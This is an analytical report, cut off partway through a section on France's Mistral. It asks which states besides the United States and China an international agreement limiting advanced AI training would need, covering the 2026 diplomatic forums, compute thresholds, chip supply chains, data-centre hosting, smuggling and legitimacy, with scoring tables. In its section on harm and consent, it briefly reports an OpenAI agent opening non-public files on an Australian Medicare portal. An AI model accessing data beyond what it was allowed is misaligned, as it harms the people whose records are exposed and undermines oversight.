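# Which states an international AI agreement needs beyond the United States and China

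## What a seat is, and which AI talks exist in late 2026

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15 per cent, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If those two governments agreed to limit advanced AI, which other states would have to join, and in what role?

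The remaining tenth is one reason to doubt that two signatures would be enough. Companies in other countries train capable models, and a few firms outside both countries make equipment that every advanced chip factory needs. A government with no large data centres can also hurt an agreement, by blocking it in an international body or by persuading others that two rich powers wrote the rules for themselves. Countries' positions vary widely. France has its own AI developers. Russia trails in AI but holds a veto in the UN Security Council. Israel has long kept its most sensitive capabilities undeclared, and Kenya, like most countries, has no frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time).

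### Parties, seats and the people in the corridor

A party to an agreement is a state that has accepted it as law. A government usually signs first and ratifies later, once its parliament or another domestic body has approved. Only ratification makes the promises fully binding. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the text accedes to it.

A seat is a place in the body that negotiates the agreement or in the body that later runs it. Members of the second body set budgets, hear accusations of cheating and sometimes change the limits. A state can be a party without having a seat. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, but only 41 sit on its Executive Council at a time. The other 152 have the same duties but no vote there. A state can also have a seat in the negotiations without becoming a party. The United States helped write the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement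 on greenhouse gases, but never ratified it.

Observers attend meetings and sometimes speak, but they do not vote or take on duties. Outsiders have no duties either, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Members can still put pressure on outsiders, for instance by refusing to sell them AI chips, and a state may end up following rules it had no part in writing. So asking whether Kenya or France must "be in" means asking separately whether the agreement fails unless that state binds itself and whether it fails unless that state gets a say.

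The best-known agreement with unequal roles is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has two classes of party. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others build them. All parties undertake to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Because the cutoff date is fixed, no other state can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even if it builds nuclear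 weapons. France and China did not join until 1992. Kenya is a party as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Israel has never joined.

### Why "non-aligned" fits only loosely

"Non-aligned" ordinarily refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, founded during the Cold War by governments that did not want to join either bloc. Of the four states, only Kenya is a member. Kenya is also a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States. President Biden gave it that status in 2024, which eases its access to American military equipment and training but does not commit the United States to defend it. Israel has the same status and is a far closer partner of the United States. France is a founding member of NATO, so it and the United States are bound by treaty to help each other if either is attacked. Russia is close to China and joined the AI organisation that China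 launched in July 2026.

For an AI agreement, a more useful test of whether a state is non-aligned is whether Washington or Beijing can deliver its signature. That test covers more countries than the Non-Aligned Movement does. France has signed an AI declaration that the United States did not sign. Kenya's president has signed a call for international control of frontier AI that neither the United States nor China has joined. Russia has its own veto and its own reasons for using it. Israel is harder to classify because its known AI commitments in 2026 closely follow the American position. The argument for counting it separately comes from nuclear policy, where Israel has stayed out of the NPT despite decades of American membership.

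### What a limit would count, and how anyone would check it

An agreement to limit advanced AI needs something to measure. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, is based on such a figure.

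As a rule of thumb, the computation needed to train one of today's language models, measured in FLOP, is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days.

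Compute is an appealing measure because developers have trouble hiding it. Ten thousand chips are expensive, use as much electricity as a small town and need a large building. European Union law already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to do extra testing and reporting. It does not prohibit training above that threshold.

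Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. As methods improve, developers reach the same ability with less compute. They also use a good deal of compute after the main training run, to refine the model and to let it reason for longer when people use it. A compute ceiling that looks strict one year may therefore permit dangerous systems a few years later. Somebody must have the power to lower it, which gives states a reason to compete for seats on any governing council.

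Verification is how parties check that others keep their promises. For a compute limit, a workable system would probably start with a count of advanced chips and a declaration of where they are. Inspectors could then visit data centres, compare electricity use with the declared activity and look at records of training runs. Intelligence agencies would keep watching with satellites and informants, as they do for missiles. All this is harder than weighing uranium because chips are small and easy to resell, the same machines train models and serve ordinary customers, and companies guard their code. No rival powers have yet run such a system for AI.

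Other countries matter to an agreement because computing power can be rented abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent capacity, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If inspectors could check a limit on computing power only in the United States and China, either country could get around it by renting capacity elsewhere.

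### The talks and texts of 2026

Governments have set up a good many places to discuss AI, and none of them has yet produced a limit on training.

| Forum or text | What it is | France | Russia | Israel | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment between two governments | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Non-binding appeal by 22 leaders | Absent at launch; later endorsement unsettled | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | Signed |
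| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Voluntary declaration by six countries and ten companies | Host and signatory | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Agreement among 29 founders to create an organisation | Not named as a founder | Founder | Not named as a founder | Unconfirmed |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion among all 193 UN members | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part |
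| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts; states as such have no seats | No state seat | No state seat | No state seat | No state seat |
| Declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Non-binding principles | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | US-led pact of ten countries on technology and supply chains | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
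| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Treaty that binds states once they ratify | Through the EU's signature | Outside | Signed | Outside |

The US-China track includes the two states that matter most but has produced very little text. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, each government published its own account. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both wordings appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.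 The drafters of a treaty on "SI" would therefore have to choose whether it covers all AI, including chatbots, or only systems that nobody has built yet.

According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). This time they reached an understanding about military AI, which is publicly known only through Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. He told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, as AsiaOne quotes him, he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The second phrase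 is much narrower and might not cover a drone's choice of a single target, which the first does.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now it is an official's account of a conversation. It may still matter, since leaders sometimes build on such conversations, but no third state could hold either side to it. It is unclear whether the formal dialogue also held its promised November session.

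On the same day in Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in a three-way declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on the International Criminal Court, and a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and it does not mention AI. Russia thus has a place beside the two leading AI powers in talks on nuclear weapons, where its arsenal makes it indispensable, but not in their talks on AI. France, also a nuclear-weapon state and a permanent member of the Security Council, took part in neither set of talks.

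### What the other governments have built

The broadest political text from outside the two powers came two months earlier. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Many of the countries are middle powers, states that have economic, technical or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in advanced AI. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, for which President William Ruto signed.

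The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Finally, they want oversight not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which matters a great deal to a country like Kenya.

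The leaders' appeal is modest and not binding. It created no agency and fixed no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also does not outright propose a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*), although several heads of AI companies had called for one days before.

Reports differ on whether France later endorsed the September appeal. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published at the launch has no French name on it, but the appeal stayed open for endorsement. The best evidence from the French government is indirect. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, France and its co-signatories list the appeal among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. This suggests some approval, but it doesn't show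 that France signed the appeal.

The Paris Call itself has fewer states and more companies. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). All of those governments except France had already signed in September. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

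The host gained promises from the companies that build the models. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong, but enforcement is unclear. The companies set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The complaint seems fair, because a firm that decides for itself when a system has gone wrong keeps most of its freedom.

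China and the United States have each gathered a group of countries. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries agreed to establish it in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries it doesn't name. These add up to 28, one short of the 29 in its title. Kenya could be one of the ten African countries, but this is unconfirmed.

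The American counterpart is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. On 15 November the United States and nine partners went further with the San Francisco Declaration, a framework for protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Israel is one of the nine, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The others are Britain, Australia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

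These memberships overlap and do not divide states into two camps. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September appeal and the San Francisco Declaration. Brazil is a founder of the Chinese-led organisation and was also a partner country at the June summit of the G7, the club of large advanced economies. France hosted that summit, and Kenya was another partner. Governments join what is on offer when joining requires little of them. A binding limit on AI would require more, so a signature on one of these declarations is weak evidence of whether a state would ratify one.

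All four states do meet in one place, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first convened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with all 193 member states entitled to a place. Its broad participation brings a different agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building (money, skills and infrastructure for countries that lack them) first, while most other participants ranked safety first. The United States took part at working level. The scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue supplies evidence, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies.

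Countries discuss military AI in separate talks. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present, including France but not the United States or China, endorsed principles for its responsible use.

### Which texts bind

The clearest example of a binding text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention does not limit training compute. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, the activities that a limit on the most powerful AI would most need to cover.

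Helping to negotiate the convention also made it easier for outside states to join. Council of Europe members, the European Union and the outside states that had helped to draft the text could sign straight away. Israel signed on the first day as one of those outside states. Kenya did not help to draft the text, so it can accede only after the convention is in force, and only if it is invited. Russia has not been a member of the Council of Europe since 2022, so it could not sign as one.

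The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization presumably creates legal duties for its members too, though duties about running an organisation differ greatly from duties to restrain AI. The other texts are political, so a government that ignores them risks little more than embarrassment.

Trump has said he does not want this to change. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him telling APEC leaders, before his talks with Xi on 19 November, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" and added that its "bad elements" need careful management. A day earlier, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had told the same gathering that the lack of global governance poses an "enormous risk". Xi has called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems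 to keep AI under human control.

Taken literally, Trump's sentence rules out even a limit agreed with China alone, since any limit is a form of control, but his conduct suggests a narrower objection. In under two months he accepted a bilateral dialogue, an incident channel and, if Bessent's account is right, a restriction on military use, each with one other government and without a supervising body. That leaves some room for a deal that two governments make and others join later, but very little for one that many states write together, at least while he is president. Not everyone in Washington agrees with him. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

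Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue. The UN Global Dialogue reconvenes in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate doesn't cover any sessions after that.

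## What a state can do to make or break an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of advanced AI, and every other government except one joins them. Whether the limit holds depends on what the absent country has. A state may need a place in the agreement on any of five grounds:

- It could build frontier AI itself.
- It controls an input that AI developers need.
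- It hosts many AI chips, whoever owns them.
- It can obstruct enforcement.
- Its people bear the harm when AI systems go wrong, or other countries would see the rules as illegitimate without its consent.

Many states qualify on only one of these grounds, but a few, such as South Korea, qualify on several. States also differ greatly in how quickly their absence could do damage. A country with many AI chips could host a forbidden training run within days, while a country that makes equipment for chip factories would need years to undermine the same limit.

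### How long a halt lasts if someone else keeps building

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft agreement and estimates of how long an incomplete halt would last. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Both figures are the time a follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how long the follower would then take to reach superintelligence.

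Evidence from 2026 supports the six-month estimate fairly well. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead at around 6.5 months, though the decimal deserves little weight because the account is second-hand. The institute calculated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

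The size of the lag depends on the measure. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026. Ties aside, a gap of that size means people preferred the American answer only about 56 per cent of the time. But a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, found it significantly behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more to a security agreement than users' preferences.

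Distillation also limits what China would gain from a one-sided American pause. A developer can use it to match another model, but needs its own computing power to go much further. The Chinese AI chip designer Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. So Chinese developers would probably catch up within months and then advance more slowly than the Americans would have.

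There is less evidence about countries other than the United States and China. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, those two account for nearly all the training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea's government counts 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and eight Korean. Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. These figures show that other countries are behind, but not by how many months.

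The "couple of years" depends on whether a developer outside the two countries can obtain more chips, as a rough calculation shows. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the best such developer can use a hundredth of the compute that the leaders used before they stopped. If it cannot obtain more chips, better algorithms close the gap in about 4.2 years (3ᵗ = 100). If its compute also grows fourfold each year, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, and the gap closes in about 1.9 years (12ᵗ = 100). The Institute for Progress's figures imply a similar pace, since closing a sixteenfold gap in 13 months requires almost thirteenfold growth a year.

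MIRI's estimate is therefore plausible if other countries can go on buying chips. If they cannot, the halt might last twice as long.

Published models could shorten the time the next developers would need to catch up. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and Brookings notes that near-frontier ones cost very little to obtain. A developer in Seoul or Paris could start from the last Chinese model released before the halt instead of repeating its training run. Algorithms may also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. But progress might slow once most of the world's researchers had stopped publishing. A range of one to five years is easier to defend than any single figure, and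 the governments of the next developers would have to join within that time.

### From a chip design to a finished chip

A limit on compute is feasible mainly because so few companies can make AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team reports that American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them. Nvidia has no chip factories and sends its designs to a manufacturer, so a design is of little use to anyone who cannot complete the later production steps.

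To print the most advanced chip designs onto silicon, manufacturers need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to draw patterns thousands of times finer than a human hair. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Their mirrors come from Germany, and Japanese firms are among the main suppliers of silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings that go on them.

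TSMC makes nearly all AI processors in only a couple of plants in Taiwan. TSMC opened a plant in the United States in 2025, but the dependence on the company remains, according to La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*. Taiwanese plants also do nearly all advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit.

The memory comes mainly from South Korea. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate this market along with Micron of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that, without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. Korean export policy would therefore help determine how quickly China could build up if it left an agreement.

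Demand is already straining supply at these steps, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks processors, memory and packaging. A new entrant would need all three. China is trying to replicate every step, but its progress is slow.

If Taiwan alone stayed out, TSMC could keep shipping finished chips to buyers that no one inspects, and enough for a large training run could arrive within months. South Korea's absence would do damage more slowly, because memory is useless without a processor. If the Netherlands stayed out and ASML sold to anyone, the buyers would still have to build factories, train engineers and get the machines to work reliably, which usually takes several years. But that damage would be hard to undo, because once a second chip industry existed outside the agreement, members could no longer limit compute by watching a handful of plants.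 Japan's materials would help such an industry but could not create it.

Washington already holds part of this leverage. Its foreign direct product rules apply to some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes. The United States can therefore block some Dutch sales even if the Netherlands doesn't sign the agreement. But export rules don't give inspectors the right to enter a Dutch or Taiwanese plant and compare its shipping records with a buyer's declarations. The agreement needs the host government's consent for those inspections.

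It is not always obvious which government that is. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record separately where the supplying firms have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 is produced or carried out in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced or carried out in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location proves that a government controls the activity. An agreement may need both states, because the state with the headquarters can usually restrict the company's sales and the state with the plant can let inspectors in.

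Taiwan would be hard to include as a signatory because most governments do not recognise it as a state, it has no seat at the United Nations, and Beijing would object to its signature on a treaty. An agreement could follow the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent for inspection, since it checks Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member.

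### Where the chips end up

The newest figures on AI computing capacity come from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. This is nearly twice the tenth implied by the UN panel's figures, which cover only the 500 largest AI supercomputers. According to a Hindi explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live, India's share is 1.6 per cent.

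The American lead is growing. The United States obtained 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, which work well because almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging and then crosses a border.

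Other counts measure different things. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the electrical capacity of AI data centres from disclosed plans. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives the capacity of data centres of every kind, and La Nación reports Stanford University's count of sites.

| What is counted | United States | China | Other countries | Source |
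|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, share of world total | 72% | About 10% | India 1.6% | Epoch AI; ABP Live |
| AI data-centre power by 2030, from disclosed plans (world: 48.5 GW) | 35.3 GW | 2.5 GW | UK 1.4 GW | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
| Power of all data centres (world: 67.7 GW) | 29.2 GW | 8.5 GW | Germany 5.5 GW; UK 2 GW; Japan 1.7 GW | Computer Weekly |
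| Number of data centres | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529; UK 523; France 322; Netherlands 298; Russia 251 | La Nación |

The number of data centres in a state is the least useful measure of its AI capacity, because one very large centre can have more computing power than dozens of small ones. Russia's 251 sites therefore do not make it an AI power.

The Gulf states have ambitious plans, but there are few reliable figures for the computing capacity already operating there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how they are courting AI developers with energy and capital. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of at least a gigawatt each, which total 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 GW in Brazil. Many of these projects may never open. One count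 of disclosed plans ranks Britain third in the world for 2030 with 1.4 GW, so its figure for the UAE must be lower.

Some published rankings count such plans as working machines. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with computing power equal to 23.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit, and China with only 400,000. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the combined total for more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centres, some still under construction, at about 12 million, so the UAE alone cannot have almost twice that.

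Even careful datasets have large gaps. Liang reports that those 60 or so sites represent only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so most of it is in places that nobody has listed individually. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all China's AI compute. It made one estimate from allegations about how chips left legal channels and another from evidence of their resale in China, and the two overlap substantially. But the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which would make it a poor starting point for inspectors who have to declare that they have found everything.

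A chip can be in one country and controlled from another. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can often rent chips on another continent. If a Chinese company trained a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, the Chinese, American and Malaysian governments would each have some control over the work, but only Malaysia could inspect the site without another government's consent.

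If only a host country stayed out, a breach could take just a few days. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that ceiling in about three days, and a thousand would take about a month. The draft also prohibits keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 16 would need about five years to reach the ceiling.

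Host countries need Washington's cooperation to fill their data centres with chips. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) that Nvidia sought licences to send more than 1.1 million chips to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. American officials returned all five applications without review. The United States can stop a host from expanding its data centres, but it cannot easily recover chips that have already arrived.

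### How a state without chips can get in the way

A government can weaken enforcement without building or hosting anything. Russia, for example, could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. An agreement that relied on the Council to punish violations would fail the first time a permanent member used its veto. Under the MIRI draft, members would apply sanctions themselves, so a Russian veto could not stop them.

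Poor border control weakens an agreement more gradually. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, nor does it show that Malaysia's government took part. A transit state can damage an agreement simply because its customs service is small or focused on other things.

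Researchers are even easier to move than chips. According to Scher and colleagues, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A country that offered a few hundred of them visas, salaries and freedom from the agreement's rules could attract them within months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also worries that member states might secretly send their own research to such a country. Members have to spend resources monitoring each country outside the agreement, even if it does nothing wrong.

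Nuclear weapons give a state outside the agreement another kind of protection. The MIRI draft allows members, as a last resort, to disrupt a dangerous AI project abroad. Members might threaten a data centre in a small country, but few leaders would order an attack on one in Russia. This protection matters only once a state has a data centre worth attacking, which requires chips from a supply chain that other states control.

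### Harm and consent

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia's claim to a say in an AI agreement rests on the fact that this incident affected it. It did not build the agent, hosts little of the world's AI compute, and could not have stopped an American company from training the system.

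The incident is small compared with the catastrophes that MIRI wants to prevent, and a ceiling on future training would not have stopped a system that already existed. Australia needed prompt notice, access to the records of what the agent did, and a way to demand changes from the company. The US-China incident channel gives Australia none of these because Australia isn't on it.

Rules can also hurt people whose governments had no part in making them. Also in June, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Brookings reports that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide until the government lifted the order.

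The all-affected principle in political philosophy holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It is a natural basis for objecting to a treaty that two governments write for everybody. If superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI fears, then every country's survival could depend on how the two leading powers manage it.

But the principle then gives everyone a seat. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, by this reasoning, almost everyone would deserve a vote on almost everything. The principle is also circular, since nobody can tell who will be affected until somebody has chosen which options to consider. The practical objection is speed. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, members would have to cut the compute ceiling to a third each year to hold capabilities where they are. A body in which 193 governments each had a veto would struggle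 to do that even once. Scher and colleagues therefore want few parties to have the power to change the rules, and their draft starts with an executive council of only the United States and China. They expect to admit others that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but Australia's experience in June would give it neither.

A narrower principle would give a say only to those who have to obey the rules. That would include every party to the agreement and outsiders whom members force to comply, but it would exclude people who are harmed by AI and have no duties under the agreement. Stakes also differ, and a say can take different forms. The objection is convincing against giving every affected state an equal vote or a veto, but much weaker against giving each a right to information and a hearing, which would delay the agreement only a little.

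A chip limit would still work if Kenya or Australia alone stayed out. But if others followed, the agreement could lose legitimacy over several years as it came to look like a cartel of rich countries. Governments that saw it that way would have less reason to admit inspectors or chase smugglers, and enforcement could fail.

### Thirteen states compared

The table at the end scores thirteen states on the five grounds, from 0 (its absence would change little) to 3 (its absence could defeat the agreement). The scores are rough judgements that assume the United States and China have joined, the agreement limits training by controlling chips, and only the state in question stays out. Adding up a row would be misleading, because a single 3 is enough to cause serious trouble.

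The Netherlands may matter more to a chip-based agreement than Russia does, even though it has no nuclear weapons or Security Council veto and is not a leading developer of AI. The agreement has to include the Dutch company ASML, because nobody else makes its chipmaking machines. Russia's main means of obstruction is its veto, which drafters can avoid by leaving the Security Council out of enforcement, as MIRI's drafters did. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with far less compute, or if the agreement is about military use, the Dutch advantage shrinks and Russia's weapons count for more.

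France and Britain score lower than Russia for obstruction, although all three have the same veto. Neither France nor Britain has used it since 1989. The UAE would score higher as a host if it completed its announced projects.

| State | Builds frontier AI | Controls an input | Hosts chips | Obstructs | Harm or consent | What its absence would probably do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unmonitored chips reach buyers within months |
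| Netherlands | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rival chip factories appear over several years |
| South Korea | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Its developers approach the frontier in a couple of years |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rival chip factories obtain materials more easily |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Foreign developers rent chips for forbidden training, within days or months |
| Malaysia | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Smuggling and chip rental grow within months |
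| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Its developers approach the frontier in a couple of years |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Researchers move there from member states within months |
| India | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Other developing countries hesitate to join |
| Russia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Enforcement through the Security Council stops at once |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Suspicion of undeclared research grows |
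| Australia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | People harmed by foreign systems have no hearing |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Little, unless other states follow |

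## France: a state with its own AI developers

France's chance of building frontier AI depends mostly on one company, Mistral. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*. Mistral now has more than 125 large customers, including Airbus and the bank HSBC. Most of its models are open-weight, so customers can run them on their own machines without sending data to an American firm.

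### How far Mistral is from the frontier

Mistral launched a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. It scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading model at the time scored 58. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher.

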